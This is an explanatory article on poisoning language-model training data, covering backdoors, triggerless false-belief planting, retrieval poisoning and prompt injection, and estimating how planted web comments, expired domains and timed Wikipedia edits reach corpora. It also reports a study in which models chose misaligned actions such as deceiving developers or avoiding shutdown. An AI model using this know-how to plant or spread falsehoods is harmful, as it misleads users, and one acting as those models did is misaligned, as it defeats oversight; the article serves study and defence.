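# Training-data poisoning: how planted text in a corpus changes what language models say

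## What is training-data poisoning?

Training-data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it similarly in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, as an adversary controlling a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. The attacker does not have to break into the developer's systems or tamper with the finished model. Most of a chatbot's training data is text from the public web, which almost anyone can add to.

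Tarnwick, a fictional maker of electric kettles, has never recalled a product. A rival wants chatbots to tell people that Tarnwick recalled its kettles in 2021 after several caught fire, so it tries to get that claim into the text that developers will use to train their next models.

### From web text to chatbot

A language model handles text as tokens, short pieces that are often a whole word and sometimes part of one. A rare name such as Tarnwick may take two or three. A model learns from a collection of text called a corpus, which can run to trillions of tokens. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, an open corpus, come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

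Training begins with pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to give the actual next token a higher probability. Repeating this across the whole corpus produces a base model. A base model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, because it may well follow a question with more questions on the same subject. Post-training turns it into a chatbot, using instructions, example conversations and human preferences between answers. Some developers also do continued pretraining, which trains an already pretrained model to predict the next token in new text, for instance to cover a specialist field.

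An attacker can target any of these stages. To poison pretraining, Tarnwick's rival only has to get text onto pages that a crawler may visit. Post-training data are scarcer and better guarded. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, consider tampering at that stage more potent but arguably less practical, because developers often check such data by hand. Souly and colleagues (2025), however, note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that fine-tuning data often come from outside contractors, whose ranks an attacker could join.

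Continued pretraining matters here largely because researchers use it as a cheaper substitute for pretraining a model from scratch. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight existing models further on text that included statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The planted text in such an experiment comes late in training and is concentrated, so the result may not carry over to a claim scattered thinly through trillions of tokens.

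Researchers measure the amount of planted text in two ways. The poison rate is planted text as a fraction of all training tokens, and the dose is the absolute number of planted documents or statements. A low poison rate can still mean a large amount of planted text. In one of their experiments, Tian and Rizoiu used a dose of 100 passages within a budget of 256,000 tokens, a poison rate of 1.76%, or roughly 4,500 planted tokens. Zhang and colleagues pretrained on 100 billion tokens at a rate of 0.1%, or 100 million planted tokens. On the open web, an attacker does not directly set either figure, because much of what anyone posts never reaches a finished corpus. The chance that a planted text reaches the corpus is its inclusion probability.

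### General damage, backdoors and changed statements

Some attackers only want to make a model perform worse. An attacker targeting Tarnwick, for example, could corrupt the training data for the company's own customer-service bot until its answers are useless. NIST calls this availability poisoning and considers it usually detectable, because the model's ordinary performance scores drop.

A backdoor is harder to find because the planted behaviour appears only when the prompt contains its trigger, a particular word or phrase. A model with a Tarnwick backdoor would describe the company correctly to nearly everybody and mention the fictitious recall only when the prompt contained, say, an odd string of characters. Zhang and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish. Some models did so up to 100% of the time when the trigger was in the prompt. Without it, the poisoned models'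 output was indistinguishable from that of clean ones, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have had little evidence of the poisoning.

Triggerless poisoning changes the answers to ordinary questions, for every user. Anyone who asks whether Tarnwick kettles are safe hears about the recall. Zhang and colleagues tried four attacks, and only one, which they call belief manipulation, did not use a trigger. For it, they planted dialogues in which an assistant always favoured one product over another or always got a factual comparison wrong, for example by saying that California is larger than Texas.

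Anyone who asks about the affected topic can see a triggerless change, but general exams are a poor way to catch it. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on false capitals and then gave it MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Its accuracy was 4.39 percentage points lower than before that training. But it scored only 0.31 points below a matched control, a model that goes through the same training with truthful or neutral text in place of the planted text. That gap is too small to distinguish from chance, so nearly all of the drop came from the additional training rather than the falsehoods.

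The line between triggered and triggerless poisoning is not always clear. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, made a language model write negative sentences about the iPhone, and they call "Apple iPhone" the trigger phrase. Questions about the iPhone normally name it, though, and when the trigger is just the name of the topic, the attack affects users in the same way as a triggerless one. The useful test is whether a prompt must contain anything that an ordinary question on the topic would not.

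### More text on a topic, or a different mix of answers

Planting text about Tarnwick can change a corpus's topic share and claim share. Topic share is the fraction of the corpus that is about Tarnwick. Claim share is the fraction of texts on a given question that give a particular answer.

Suppose a corpus holds a million documents of equal length, of which 100 are about Tarnwick. Twenty of those discuss whether the company has ever recalled a kettle; 18 correctly say it has not, and two repeat a rumour that it has. The topic share is 0.01%, and the claim share of the false answer is 2/20, or 10%. The rival then gets 60 documents claiming there was a recall into the corpus. This raises the topic share to only about 0.016%, but the claim share to 62/80, or 77.5%.

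If the 60 new documents had discussed the colours of Tarnwick's kettles instead, the topic share would have risen by the same amount, but the claim share would have stayed at 10%. The rival could also raise the claim share without changing the topic share by altering existing text. Changing 12 of the 18 accurate documents would raise the claim share to 70%.

In general, if *n* texts address a question, *k* of them already give the false answer and an attacker adds *m* more that do, the claim share becomes (*k* + *m*)/(*n* + *m*). The false answer gains a majority once *m* exceeds *n* − 2*k*, which for Tarnwick means 17 documents. The claim share doesn't depend on the size of the whole corpus, so a poison rate of a few thousandths of a percent can give the false answer an overwhelming majority on a subject with few texts. Only experiments can show whether a model's answers follow the claim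 share.

Tian and Rizoiu built an experiment that separates the two shares, using a false claim that had circulated online. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action, but only 24 were charged over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained one set of models on the misleading posts and another on corrected versions of the same posts, in the same positions. The two versions contain almost the same amount of text about the fires but give different answers. The researchers trained a further set on neutral background text instead, which removes the topic altogether.

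### Attacks that leave the training data alone

Tarnwick's rival has other ways to put the recall into a chatbot's answers. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds relevant pages or documents and places them in the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. Retrieval poisoning plants text where that search will find it, without changing the model's weights. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, describes an attack in which a very small number of planted entries in a RAG database achieved a high success rate with no training.

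Prompt injection also works through what the model reads at the time of use, but its planted text contains instructions, while retrieval poisoning uses false information. For example, a web page might carry a hidden line telling any chatbot that reads it to recommend a competitor's kettle. Someone who controls the model file needs no planted text, because they can edit the weights directly or pass on a model that already carries the flaw. NIST calls this model poisoning.

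| Attack | What the attacker changes | After the planted page disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data poisoning | Text that later enters a corpus | The effect stays in any model already trained on it |
| Retrieval poisoning | Pages or documents that the chatbot looks up | The effect ends once the search index or document store drops the text |
| Prompt injection | Instructions in the prompt or in material the model reads | New conversations no longer pick up the instruction, unless a copy remains |
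| Direct editing of weights | The model's own numbers | There is no page to delete, and the effect stays |

The last column shows why it is useful to distinguish these. If a chatbot found the Tarnwick story through live search, removing the page solves most of the problem. If the story is in the weights, removing the page doesn't change existing models, and Graf and colleagues warn that a remedy may require retraining from scratch. The same page can also turn up in both today's search results and next year's corpus.

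A chatbot repeating a planted claim does not prove that anyone poisoned its training data, because it may have retrieved the claim from the web. In November 2020, Amazon opened an inquiry after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers drawn from misleading web sources. Tian and Rizoiu, who recount the episode, attribute the failure to the choice of sources, not to training. The same ambiguity affects reports that chatbots have repeated claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. A tester who switches retrieval off and asks again can at least learn whether the model produces the claim from its weights alone.

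### The same shift with no attacker

Corpora can also be corrupted by accident. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to two unrelated mistakes. Software that digitised papers from the 1950s joined words from neighbouring columns. Decades later the phrase appeared in Iranian papers, apparently through mistranslation, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. When Snoswell and colleagues gave models snippets of the original papers, GPT-3 consistently completed them with the nonsense term, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. They also found the error in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and they think it most likely entered the training data through Common Crawl.

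Nobody planned any of this, so it is not poisoning. NIST likewise leaves flaws that arise without an adversary outside its taxonomy. The two cases differ in intent, but a model trained on sixty honest mistakes about Tarnwick would have the same weights as one trained on sixty identical lies. Experiments on what false text does to a model therefore apply to accidents as much as to attacks. The bushfire posts fall somewhere between the two. They were false, but people shared them to reach other people, and if a crawler collected them, the effect on a language model would be a by-product. Calling a particular case poisoning requires evidence about who placed the text and why.

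### A short history

Poisoning attacks are older than chatbots. NIST dates the first known one to 2006. It targeted software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues showed that a spam filter would block real messages if its training data included emails marked as spam but full of words from legitimate mail. These early attacks aimed to make classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, perform worse in general. Backdoors came later. In 2017, Gu and colleagues published BadNets, in which they trained image classifiers to mislabel any picture carrying a small added patch.

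The best-known early case with a chatbot is Microsoft's Tay, released on a Wednesday in March 2016. Microsoft switched it off within 24 hours and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", according to the BBC's *Tay*. By that Friday, the company's head of research, Peter Lee, was apologising for the bot's offensive tweets (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Wallace and colleagues later listed Tay among real poisoning attacks, which is plausible but uncertain. PCWorld noted at the time that Lee did not explain how the attack worked, though many believed that users who told Tay to "repeat after me" got it both to parrot a phrase and to learn it. Parroting alone would not be poisoning, because nothing would remain in the model afterwards.

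Wallace and colleagues extended concealed poisoning to text. They first targeted a program that judges whether film reviews are positive. They wanted it to rate any text that mentioned a certain James Bond film as positive, using planted examples that never named the film. Fifty such examples made the program rate 49% of negative test sentences about the film as positive, while accuracy on other text fell by at most 0.1 points. Influencing generated text was harder. In their iPhone experiment, 150 concealed examples made nearly 20% of the model's outputs negative. They added those examples while fine-tuning a small model on about 50,000 Reddit comments, a much smaller dataset than a web-scale corpus.

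Poisoning during pretraining was largely untested until Zhang and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch on poisoned data. At a poison rate of 0.1%, three of their four attacks, including belief manipulation, still had a measurable effect after post-training. Much of the work since then has been on backdoors. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents could plant one. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that a backdoor can also affect a model's actions, making it run an attacker's command on the user's computer. Triggerless poisoning has drawn less attention, but Graf and colleagues tested it with text in the style of public web comments, and Tian and Rizoiu traced planted falsehoods from a model's direct answers to the decisions that depend on them.

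## How does a change in the corpus change an answer?

Next-token training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text. If most texts that answer a question give the same false answer, the model should favour that answer. Under simplifying assumptions, the probability of the false answer equals its claim share, the fraction of those texts that give it. Real models depart from this in several ways, some of them large.

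### From counts to probabilities

Suppose a corpus contains many sentences that begin "The number of recalls in Tarnwick's history is", and each continues with either "zero" or "one". Training on one of these sentences makes its continuation more probable. If these are the only two options, their probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of "one" lowers the probability of "zero".

The size of the adjustment depends on how far off the prediction was. Let *p* be the probability of the false answer, "one". A text with the false answer raises the model's score for it by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, while a text with the true answer lowers that score by an amount proportional to *p*. A model that already gives "one" a probability of 95% therefore changes little when it meets another "one", and a good deal when it meets a "zero". Over the whole corpus, the two pressures balance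 when

*n*_false × (1 − *p*) = *n*_true × *p*

where *n*_false and *n*_true count the texts that give each answer. Solving for *p* gives

**p(false) = n_false / (n_true + n_false)**

This is the claim share of the false answer. It does not depend on whether a claim is true. The table applies the formula to a corpus of 1 billion documents.

| Texts stating the truth | Planted false texts | Planted texts as a share of the corpus | p(false) |
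|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0.00002% | 50% |
| 200 | 1,800 | 0.00018% | 90% |
| 2 million | 200 | 0.00002% | about 0.01% |
| 2 million | 2 million | about 0.2% | 50% |

The same 200 planted texts make the false answer as likely as the true one on an obscure question and have almost no effect on a well-covered one. To give the false answer a probability *p*, an attacker needs to plant *n*_true × *p*/(1 − *p*) texts, where *n*_true is the number of truthful texts in the corpus. For 10%, that is a ninth of the number of truthful texts, and for 90% it is nine times that number. By this formula, an attacker needs far fewer texts to change an answer about a small kettle maker than one about the capital of France.

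How often an answer appears depends on its probability and on how the chatbot picks its words. If the chatbot samples from its probabilities, an answer with a probability of 40% appears in about four replies out of ten. If it always picks the most probable continuation, that answer never appears until its probability passes 50%, and then it appears every time. Tian and Rizoiu score false capitals against true ones with a ratio of the same form as the formula, and they caution that this score is not the probability that the model will write the false capital. The model could also name a third city or decline to answer.

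### Learning and forgetting a fact

The formula assumes that the model has learned the proportions in its corpus, but for rarely mentioned subjects it often hasn't. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) matched trivia questions to training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when the corpus held around ten such documents, and more than 55% when it held around 10,000.

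On a second set of questions, human annotators who could see the background text did best on the questions with few relevant documents, so those questions were not simply harder. To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell substantially on questions that had lost many documents but changed little on those that had lost only a few, because the first model had rarely got those right anyway.

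Their document counts are rough. Of the 300 matched documents they checked by hand, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. But the general problem persists in later models. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on answering questions about rare subjects, notes that scaled-up models still struggle with facts that seldom appear in pretraining data and tend to confuse them with more popular ones.

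The first row of the table is therefore less certain than it looks. A model that has seen 200 texts for each answer may not have learned either properly, and might instead attribute a better-known manufacturer's recall history to Tarnwick. The formula doesn't account for this third answer.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and added a few passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. After every training step, they measured the probability the model assigned to key phrases from those passages. The probability jumped immediately each time the model trained on a passage, then fell as training moved on to other text.

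The amount a model forgot after encountering a fact was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of training steps since then, so it would forget about as much between the 10th and 100th step as between the 100th and 1,000th. Knowledge of a fact can accumulate only if the model encounters the fact again before the gain from the previous encounter has disappeared. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval that allows this the learnability threshold. They estimated it by extending their forgetting curves and expect it to differ between kinds of fact.

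This explains much of what Kandpal and colleagues observed, and it also accounts for the order of the texts, which the formula leaves out. Planted texts near the end of training have had less time to fade than truthful texts near the beginning. If the planted texts are few and scattered evenly through a long run, each may fade before the next arrives. Truthful texts on an obscure subject fade the same way, so forgetting does not consistently favour planted or truthful texts.

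The effect of repetition also differs somewhat from what the formula implies. Chang and colleagues showed the model some passages ten times verbatim and others in ten different wordings. Identical copies produced larger immediate gains but faster forgetting, and the gains were similar by the end of the measurements. With varied wording, the model also completed paraphrases of a sentence nearly as well as the original. Identical copies may matter even less in practice, because developers routinely remove duplicates before training.

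OLMo's 7-billion-parameter version learned more from each encounter with a passage than the 1-billion-parameter version did. The same advantage should make larger models better at picking up rare falsehoods. Longer pretraining, however, did not increase what a model learned from one passage, which was no more after 1.5 trillion tokens than after 170 billion.

### Claims learned in context

The formula also treats every text alike, whereas a model predicts each token from everything that comes before it. Suppose the recall story appears only in angry forum posts, while product reviewers write that there has never been a recall. A model with enough capacity can learn to continue each kind of text with its own version. A customer's question to a chatbot doesn't resemble either kind very closely, so the answer depends on which one the model's weights treat as more similar to the conversation.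 A simple count over the whole corpus cannot determine that.

An attacker who varied the style of the planted text would weaken this protection. In *Layer of Truth*, the most direct test of the formula, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) used such variation. They paired well-established facts with plausible falsehoods: Paris with Marseille as the capital of France, 79 with 78 as the atomic number of gold, and cheetah with tiger as the fastest animal. They wrote each version as encyclopaedia text, news, social media posts, forum posts and academic prose.

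They then continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, only on text about 52 of these items. They made 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of that text false, and call this fraction the poison ratio. It is in effect a claim share, and much higher than any poison rate an attacker could expect in a whole corpus.

At a ratio of 10%, the models gave the planted answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% at a ratio of 50% and to more than 55% at 90% and 100%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. According to the paper's abstract, the rate exceeds 55% at ratios of 50% and above, but in the detailed results it does so only at 90% and 100%.

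These numbers are well below the formula's predictions, mainly because many replies were ambiguous, matching neither answer. With 10% false text, the 3-billion-parameter model gave 8% false, 64% correct and 28% ambiguous answers. Excluding the ambiguous ones, 11% were false, close to the predicted 10%. Ambiguous answers typically made up 25–35% of the total at every ratio, so excluding them gives a false share of very roughly 36–51% at the 50% ratio and 73% or more at the two highest. The remaining shortfall isn't surprising, since the true answers had already appeared many times in the models' original pretraining data.

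The formula does fairly well here, but under favourable conditions. The models were trained repeatedly on only the disputed facts, with no unrelated text in between to cause forgetting.

### How the answers flipped

Churina and colleagues saved copies of the models throughout training and found that the preferred answers stayed stable for long stretches, then switched rapidly to the false ones. When all the text was false, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 of some 12,000 training steps. They suggest that a false association can build up unseen until it passes a threshold. Their scoring may explain part of the abruptness, because it records only which answer has the higher probability. A false answer's probability can climb steadily from 30% to 49% without changing the score, and then a small further increase reverses it.

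They also looked for the change inside the network. These models pass a prompt through a stack of layers, 36 in the 3-billion-parameter version, and each layer revises an internal representation of the text. A technique called the logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which answer that layer's representation would give. After poisoning with at least 50% false text, the false answer replaced the correct one mainly from layer 25 onwards. In the cheetah example, the answer was still "cheetah" two-thirds of the way through the network and changed to "tiger" at around layer 28.

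Activation patching tests whether such a location affects the answer. The researchers ran the poisoned model on a question, replaced its internal state at one layer with the state from an unpoisoned copy, and let the computation continue. This restored the preference for the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases. Patching worked best in the late layers, and it worked less well when the poisoned model favoured the falsehood more strongly.

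The late layers may stand out partly because of the method, since a state inserted near the end of the network passes through few layers that could undo the correction. Patching is evidence that the poisoning left some of the earlier computation intact, but it is not much of a remedy, because it requires a clean copy of the model, and anyone who has one could use that instead.

When the researchers asked the same questions in Russian, the models also gave fewer correct answers, but they gave unclear replies more often than the planted false answer. The share of English text that makes a claim evidently does not affect answers equally for every user.

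Churina and colleagues say the attack leaves overall performance intact, but their results only partly support this. Scores on tests of truthfulness and alignment mostly held steady. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell severely in every poisoned condition, and far less after comparable training on unpoisoned text. The models' explanations also deteriorated. Early in training, a poisoned model gave fluent justifications for its false answers, such as that helium has atomic number 4 "because it has 4 protons in its nucleus". Later it still gave the false answers but often produced repetitive fragments when asked to justify them. This damage would make the poisoning easier to notice.

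### Rare and widely covered subjects

According to the formula, having little coverage in the corpus makes a subject vulnerable. In *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, Peng, Wu and Chen (2025) tested ten pairs of subjects, each matching a prominent subject with a more obscure one from the same field. Nvidia, for example, was paired with Lattice Semiconductor, a much smaller chip company. The researchers changed one detail in each of a set of accurate texts, such as Nvidia's founding year from 1993 to 1990, and turned the altered texts into questions and answers for fine-tuning. With 200 poisoned samples, errors about the altered details rose by 34.9 percentage points for prominent subjects and 53.6 points for obscure ones. It took about 40% fewer poisoned samples to do the same damage to obscure subjects.

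The direction of the effect fits the formula, but its size for prominent subjects does not. The web contains so much text about Nvidia that, if only the number of texts mattered, 200 false samples should hardly have changed the models' answers about its founding date. The stage of training probably explains most of the difference. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, mostly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The planted samples were therefore concentrated at the end of training, long after the truthful texts in pretraining. Heavy coverage may protect a fact much better when the false and truthful texts are mixed in the same pretraining run.

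When the researchers mixed the poisoned samples with 49 or 99 times as much ordinary Wikipedia text, errors became less frequent, but obscure subjects remained more vulnerable. The added text lowers the poison rate but contains few, if any, correct statements of the disputed detail. The formula would predict no change, so the drop in errors is another sign that surrounding text matters.

Consistent alterations also had more effect than random ones. Peng and colleagues compared their single, repeated alteration with texts that contained random errors in several places. At a dilution of 99 to 1, the repeated alteration raised errors by about 33% more for prominent subjects and 65% more for obscure ones. They attribute this to identical alterations pushing the weights in the same direction each time, while random ones partly cancel out. The same conclusion follows from the formula, because sixty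 texts that date Tarnwick's recall to 2021 all support one false answer, while sixty texts with sixty different dates each support a different one.

It is less clear why prominent subjects resist poisoning better. Peng and colleagues propose that a network stores frequently mentioned facts redundantly, and that links to related subjects help it recover them. In support of the first idea, they found that models of about 70 billion parameters resisted poisoning better than models of 7 or 8 billion. For the second, they note that false text about Nvidia also raised errors about its competitor AMD, to around 15% in one comparison, while false text about obscure subjects affected related subjects less. Both findings are consistent with the proposal but do not prove it.

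The experiment has two limitations as evidence about claim share. Peng and colleagues judged prominence by Google searches and Wikipedia page views rather than by counting texts in a corpus. They also measured wrong answers of any kind, so the 53.6 points may include replies that were neither true nor the planted falsehood.

In contrast to Peng and colleagues, *Layer of Truth* reports that concrete, frequently mentioned facts shifted more than specialised ones. This is weak evidence against their result, because the comparison covers 52 items, mostly general knowledge, and none as obscure as a minor company's founding date. But it suggests that how easily a fact can be overwritten depends on more than its coverage.

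### More text about a subject

Fewer experiments vary a subject's topic share, and none covered here isolates it completely. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It varied how much text about AI systems was in a model's pretraining data, to test whether stories about harmful AI make a model behave harmfully when it acts as an AI assistant.

One study compared language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, replacing 9.3% of the main pretraining data with other text. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was aligned, meaning in keeping with what developers and users intend, and the other was misaligned, such as deceiving the model's developers or avoiding being shut down. On questions drawn from articles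 about AI safety, the model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on filtered text chose it 31% of the time. On a separate set drawn from textbooks, the rates were 40% and 22%.

Removing text about a subject therefore changed the answers but did not make them neutral. A model that must choose between two options still picks one, using what it learned from other subjects. The filter also specifically targeted villainous machines from fiction, so some of the fall may come from a change in the text's slant.

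Two further models were trained on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of training tokens. One model got stories and articles in which AI systems chose the aligned action, and its rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. The other got a nearly equal number in which AI systems chose the misaligned action, and its rate rose only to 51%. Nobody had written synthetic documents for the textbook questions, but the aligned documents still lowered the rate on them from 40% to 6%, while the misaligned ones had no effect.

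That asymmetry is hard to explain by simply counting documents. If the choices had followed the claim share, lowering the rate from 45% to 9% would have required four times as many aligned documents as relevant existing texts. The same number of misaligned documents should then have raised the rate to 89%. The formula describes competing answers to a factual question, but this experiment measured choices of action, which may depend on much more than the number of similar stories, so it would be unwise to use the formula to predict how planted text changes a model's conduct.

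Timing also mattered in the experiment. Tice and colleagues trained more models, adding the synthetic documents only in the last tenth of training or in a short extra stage at the end. Before post-training, these late additions changed the models' choices more than documents spread through the entire run, even though their total was only about a tenth as large, as the forgetting curves would suggest.

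The results changed again after post-training, in which all the models went through the same 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference comparisons. When the models were then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model picked the misaligned action 34% of the time and the one trained on aligned stories 9%. But the model trained throughout on misaligned stories now did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to suppress. They did only one training run per condition, so part of the difference may be chance.

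A planted fact could well survive post-training. Post-training data contain many examples of how an assistant should behave, but they are unlikely to mention whether Tarnwick ever recalled a kettle, so they probably won't contradict the false answer directly. The product preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted during pretraining survived post-training.

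## How does planted text get into a training corpus?

A planted page can influence a model only if a crawler fetches it and the developer's cleaning steps leave it in. The developers of Dolma 3 started with 252.6 billion web documents but used only 3.15 billion of them, about one in 80, to train their model Olmo 3. An attacker therefore needs either a source that developers are almost certain to use or enough planted pages for some to get through.

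### From crawl to corpus

A crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Some sites block crawlers, so their text never enters Common Crawl's archive. Common Crawl saves each page's code as the website's server sends it, without running the scripts that many pages use to load more content. Other software then extracts the readable text and discards menus and similar clutter.

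Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe how they turned 104 of these crawls into the web portion of Dolma 3.

| Step | What it removes | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling and text extraction | Page code, menus and other clutter | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based and language filters | Spam and adult sites, very short or long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, pages not in English | 38.8 billion |
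| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicate removal | Pages that differ only slightly, for instance in a header | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | Long passages that recur across documents | 9.7 billion |
| Selection by topic and quality | Low-scoring pages, with more from some topics than others | 3.15 billion |

Deduplication makes mass copying a poor strategy. If Tarnwick's rival put the same false press release on 60 websites, the corpus might end up with only one copy. In the earlier example, where two of 20 texts already mentioned a recall, that one copy would raise the claim share of the false answer from 10% to about 14%. Keeping all 60 copies would raise it to 77.5%.

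In the last step, Ettinger and colleagues sorted the pages into 24 topics and scored them with a quality classifier they had trained to distinguish instruction data and clear explanations from ordinary web text. They dropped the lowest-scoring pages and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. A model could therefore train on a planted text several times if it was on a highly rated page.

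None of these steps checks whether a statement is true. A well-written paragraph about Tarnwick's recall would probably score about as well as one saying there was never a recall. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of tools that feed junk to AI crawlers, reproduced several cleaning pipelines and found that texts from published poisoning attacks passed at rates close to those of comparable clean texts. Deliberately flawed code from the tool Poison Fountain passed one pipeline 93.6% of the time, although an audit found defects in about two-thirds of the code it covered.

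The same study found a junk page in FineWeb, an open corpus that developers can download and use. Two of Common Crawl's monthly crawls had captured 36 pages produced by tools that trap crawlers in a maze of machine-generated pages. FineWeb kept more than 443 million documents from those crawls, including one of the 36, which came from a tool called Nepenthes. The page contained phrases such as "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter rated it as English with a confidence of 0.985. One page won't change a model, and 36 are too few to give a reliable survival rate, but the case confirms that text meant to spoil training data can end up in a training corpus.

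### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether anyone could do so in practice, and described two attacks on sources that developers were known to use.

One attack exploits datasets that consist of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists the addresses of about 400 million images along with their captions, and each user downloads the images from the original websites, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can decide what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

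Researchers bought expired domains that ten image datasets linked to, to find out whether people still downloaded those datasets. They logged the requests and returned an error message instead of an image. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already used this attack by searching two datasets for domains whose owner and images had both changed. The only match belonged to a domain reseller that was showing advertisements.

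This attack matters more for image models than for language models. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so buying a domain today can affect only later crawls, not the copy saved last year.

The other attack targets Wikipedia. Developers generally train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if a snapshot captures an article before they do, the false text stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could predict the timing of snapshots well enough to exploit this.

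Carlini and colleagues estimated the chance of success from records of past edits and snapshots, without changing any articles. An attacker making one timed edit per article could have got false text into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers did not expect anyone to alter that many articles, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals. But Tarnwick's rival would need to change only one article, and for an obscure company that article could be much of what the corpus contains about it.

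Some of these weaknesses have since become harder to exploit. Six of the datasets now include a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that can show whether the file has changed, and the most popular download program can check it. The check is optional, partly because it also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. In one 2018 collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes.

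Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the snapshot problem. The effect on a particular model depends on which snapshot its developer uses. Dolma 3 uses one from March 2023, which excludes later edits but still contains any vandalism present when it was taken.

### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia provides only 0.067% of the documents available for Dolma 3. Most of the rest are ordinary web pages, and some of those let visitors post comments. Graf and colleagues developed an analysis called HalfLife to estimate how likely a planted comment is to end up in a corpus. It multiplies three probabilities:

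**P(inclusion) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)**

Each probability applies only to the pages that passed the previous stage. For public comments, the values are

3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

(The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.)

Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl and found signs of a comment system on 3.4%. The share an attacker could use is probably smaller, because in a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429 (23%) had forms that accepted comments without an account.

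The researchers replaced real comments in saved copies of web pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the extraction software that Dolma 3 uses, and 71.9% of the planted comments remained in the resulting text. They also posted comments on private test sites to confirm that these appeared in the pages' code, where a crawler could capture them.

For the final value, they ran the extracted pages through Dolma 3's filters. The rule-based filters kept 28.8% of the pages, the language filters kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained. Together, the filters kept about 5.5% of the extracted pages.

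Planting a comment made little difference to whether a page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, and Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference significant. They also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve the pass rate, probably because the filters score whole pages and a short comment is only a small part of one.

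Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is about half as large at 0.067%. The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, and reaching it would require an attacker to post on every page with a comment system, whereas Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of the documents left after cleaning. Wikipedia's share rises to about 0.11% in the final training mix. The comparison suggests that comments could reach a lot of training data, but not that a realistic attacker would plant more text than Wikipedia contains.

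### How many attempts would an attacker need?

To get *n* planted documents into the corpus, an attacker would on average have to try *n*/*p* pages, where *p* is the inclusion probability. For 250 documents, the number that Souly and colleagues found could plant a backdoor, this gives

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages
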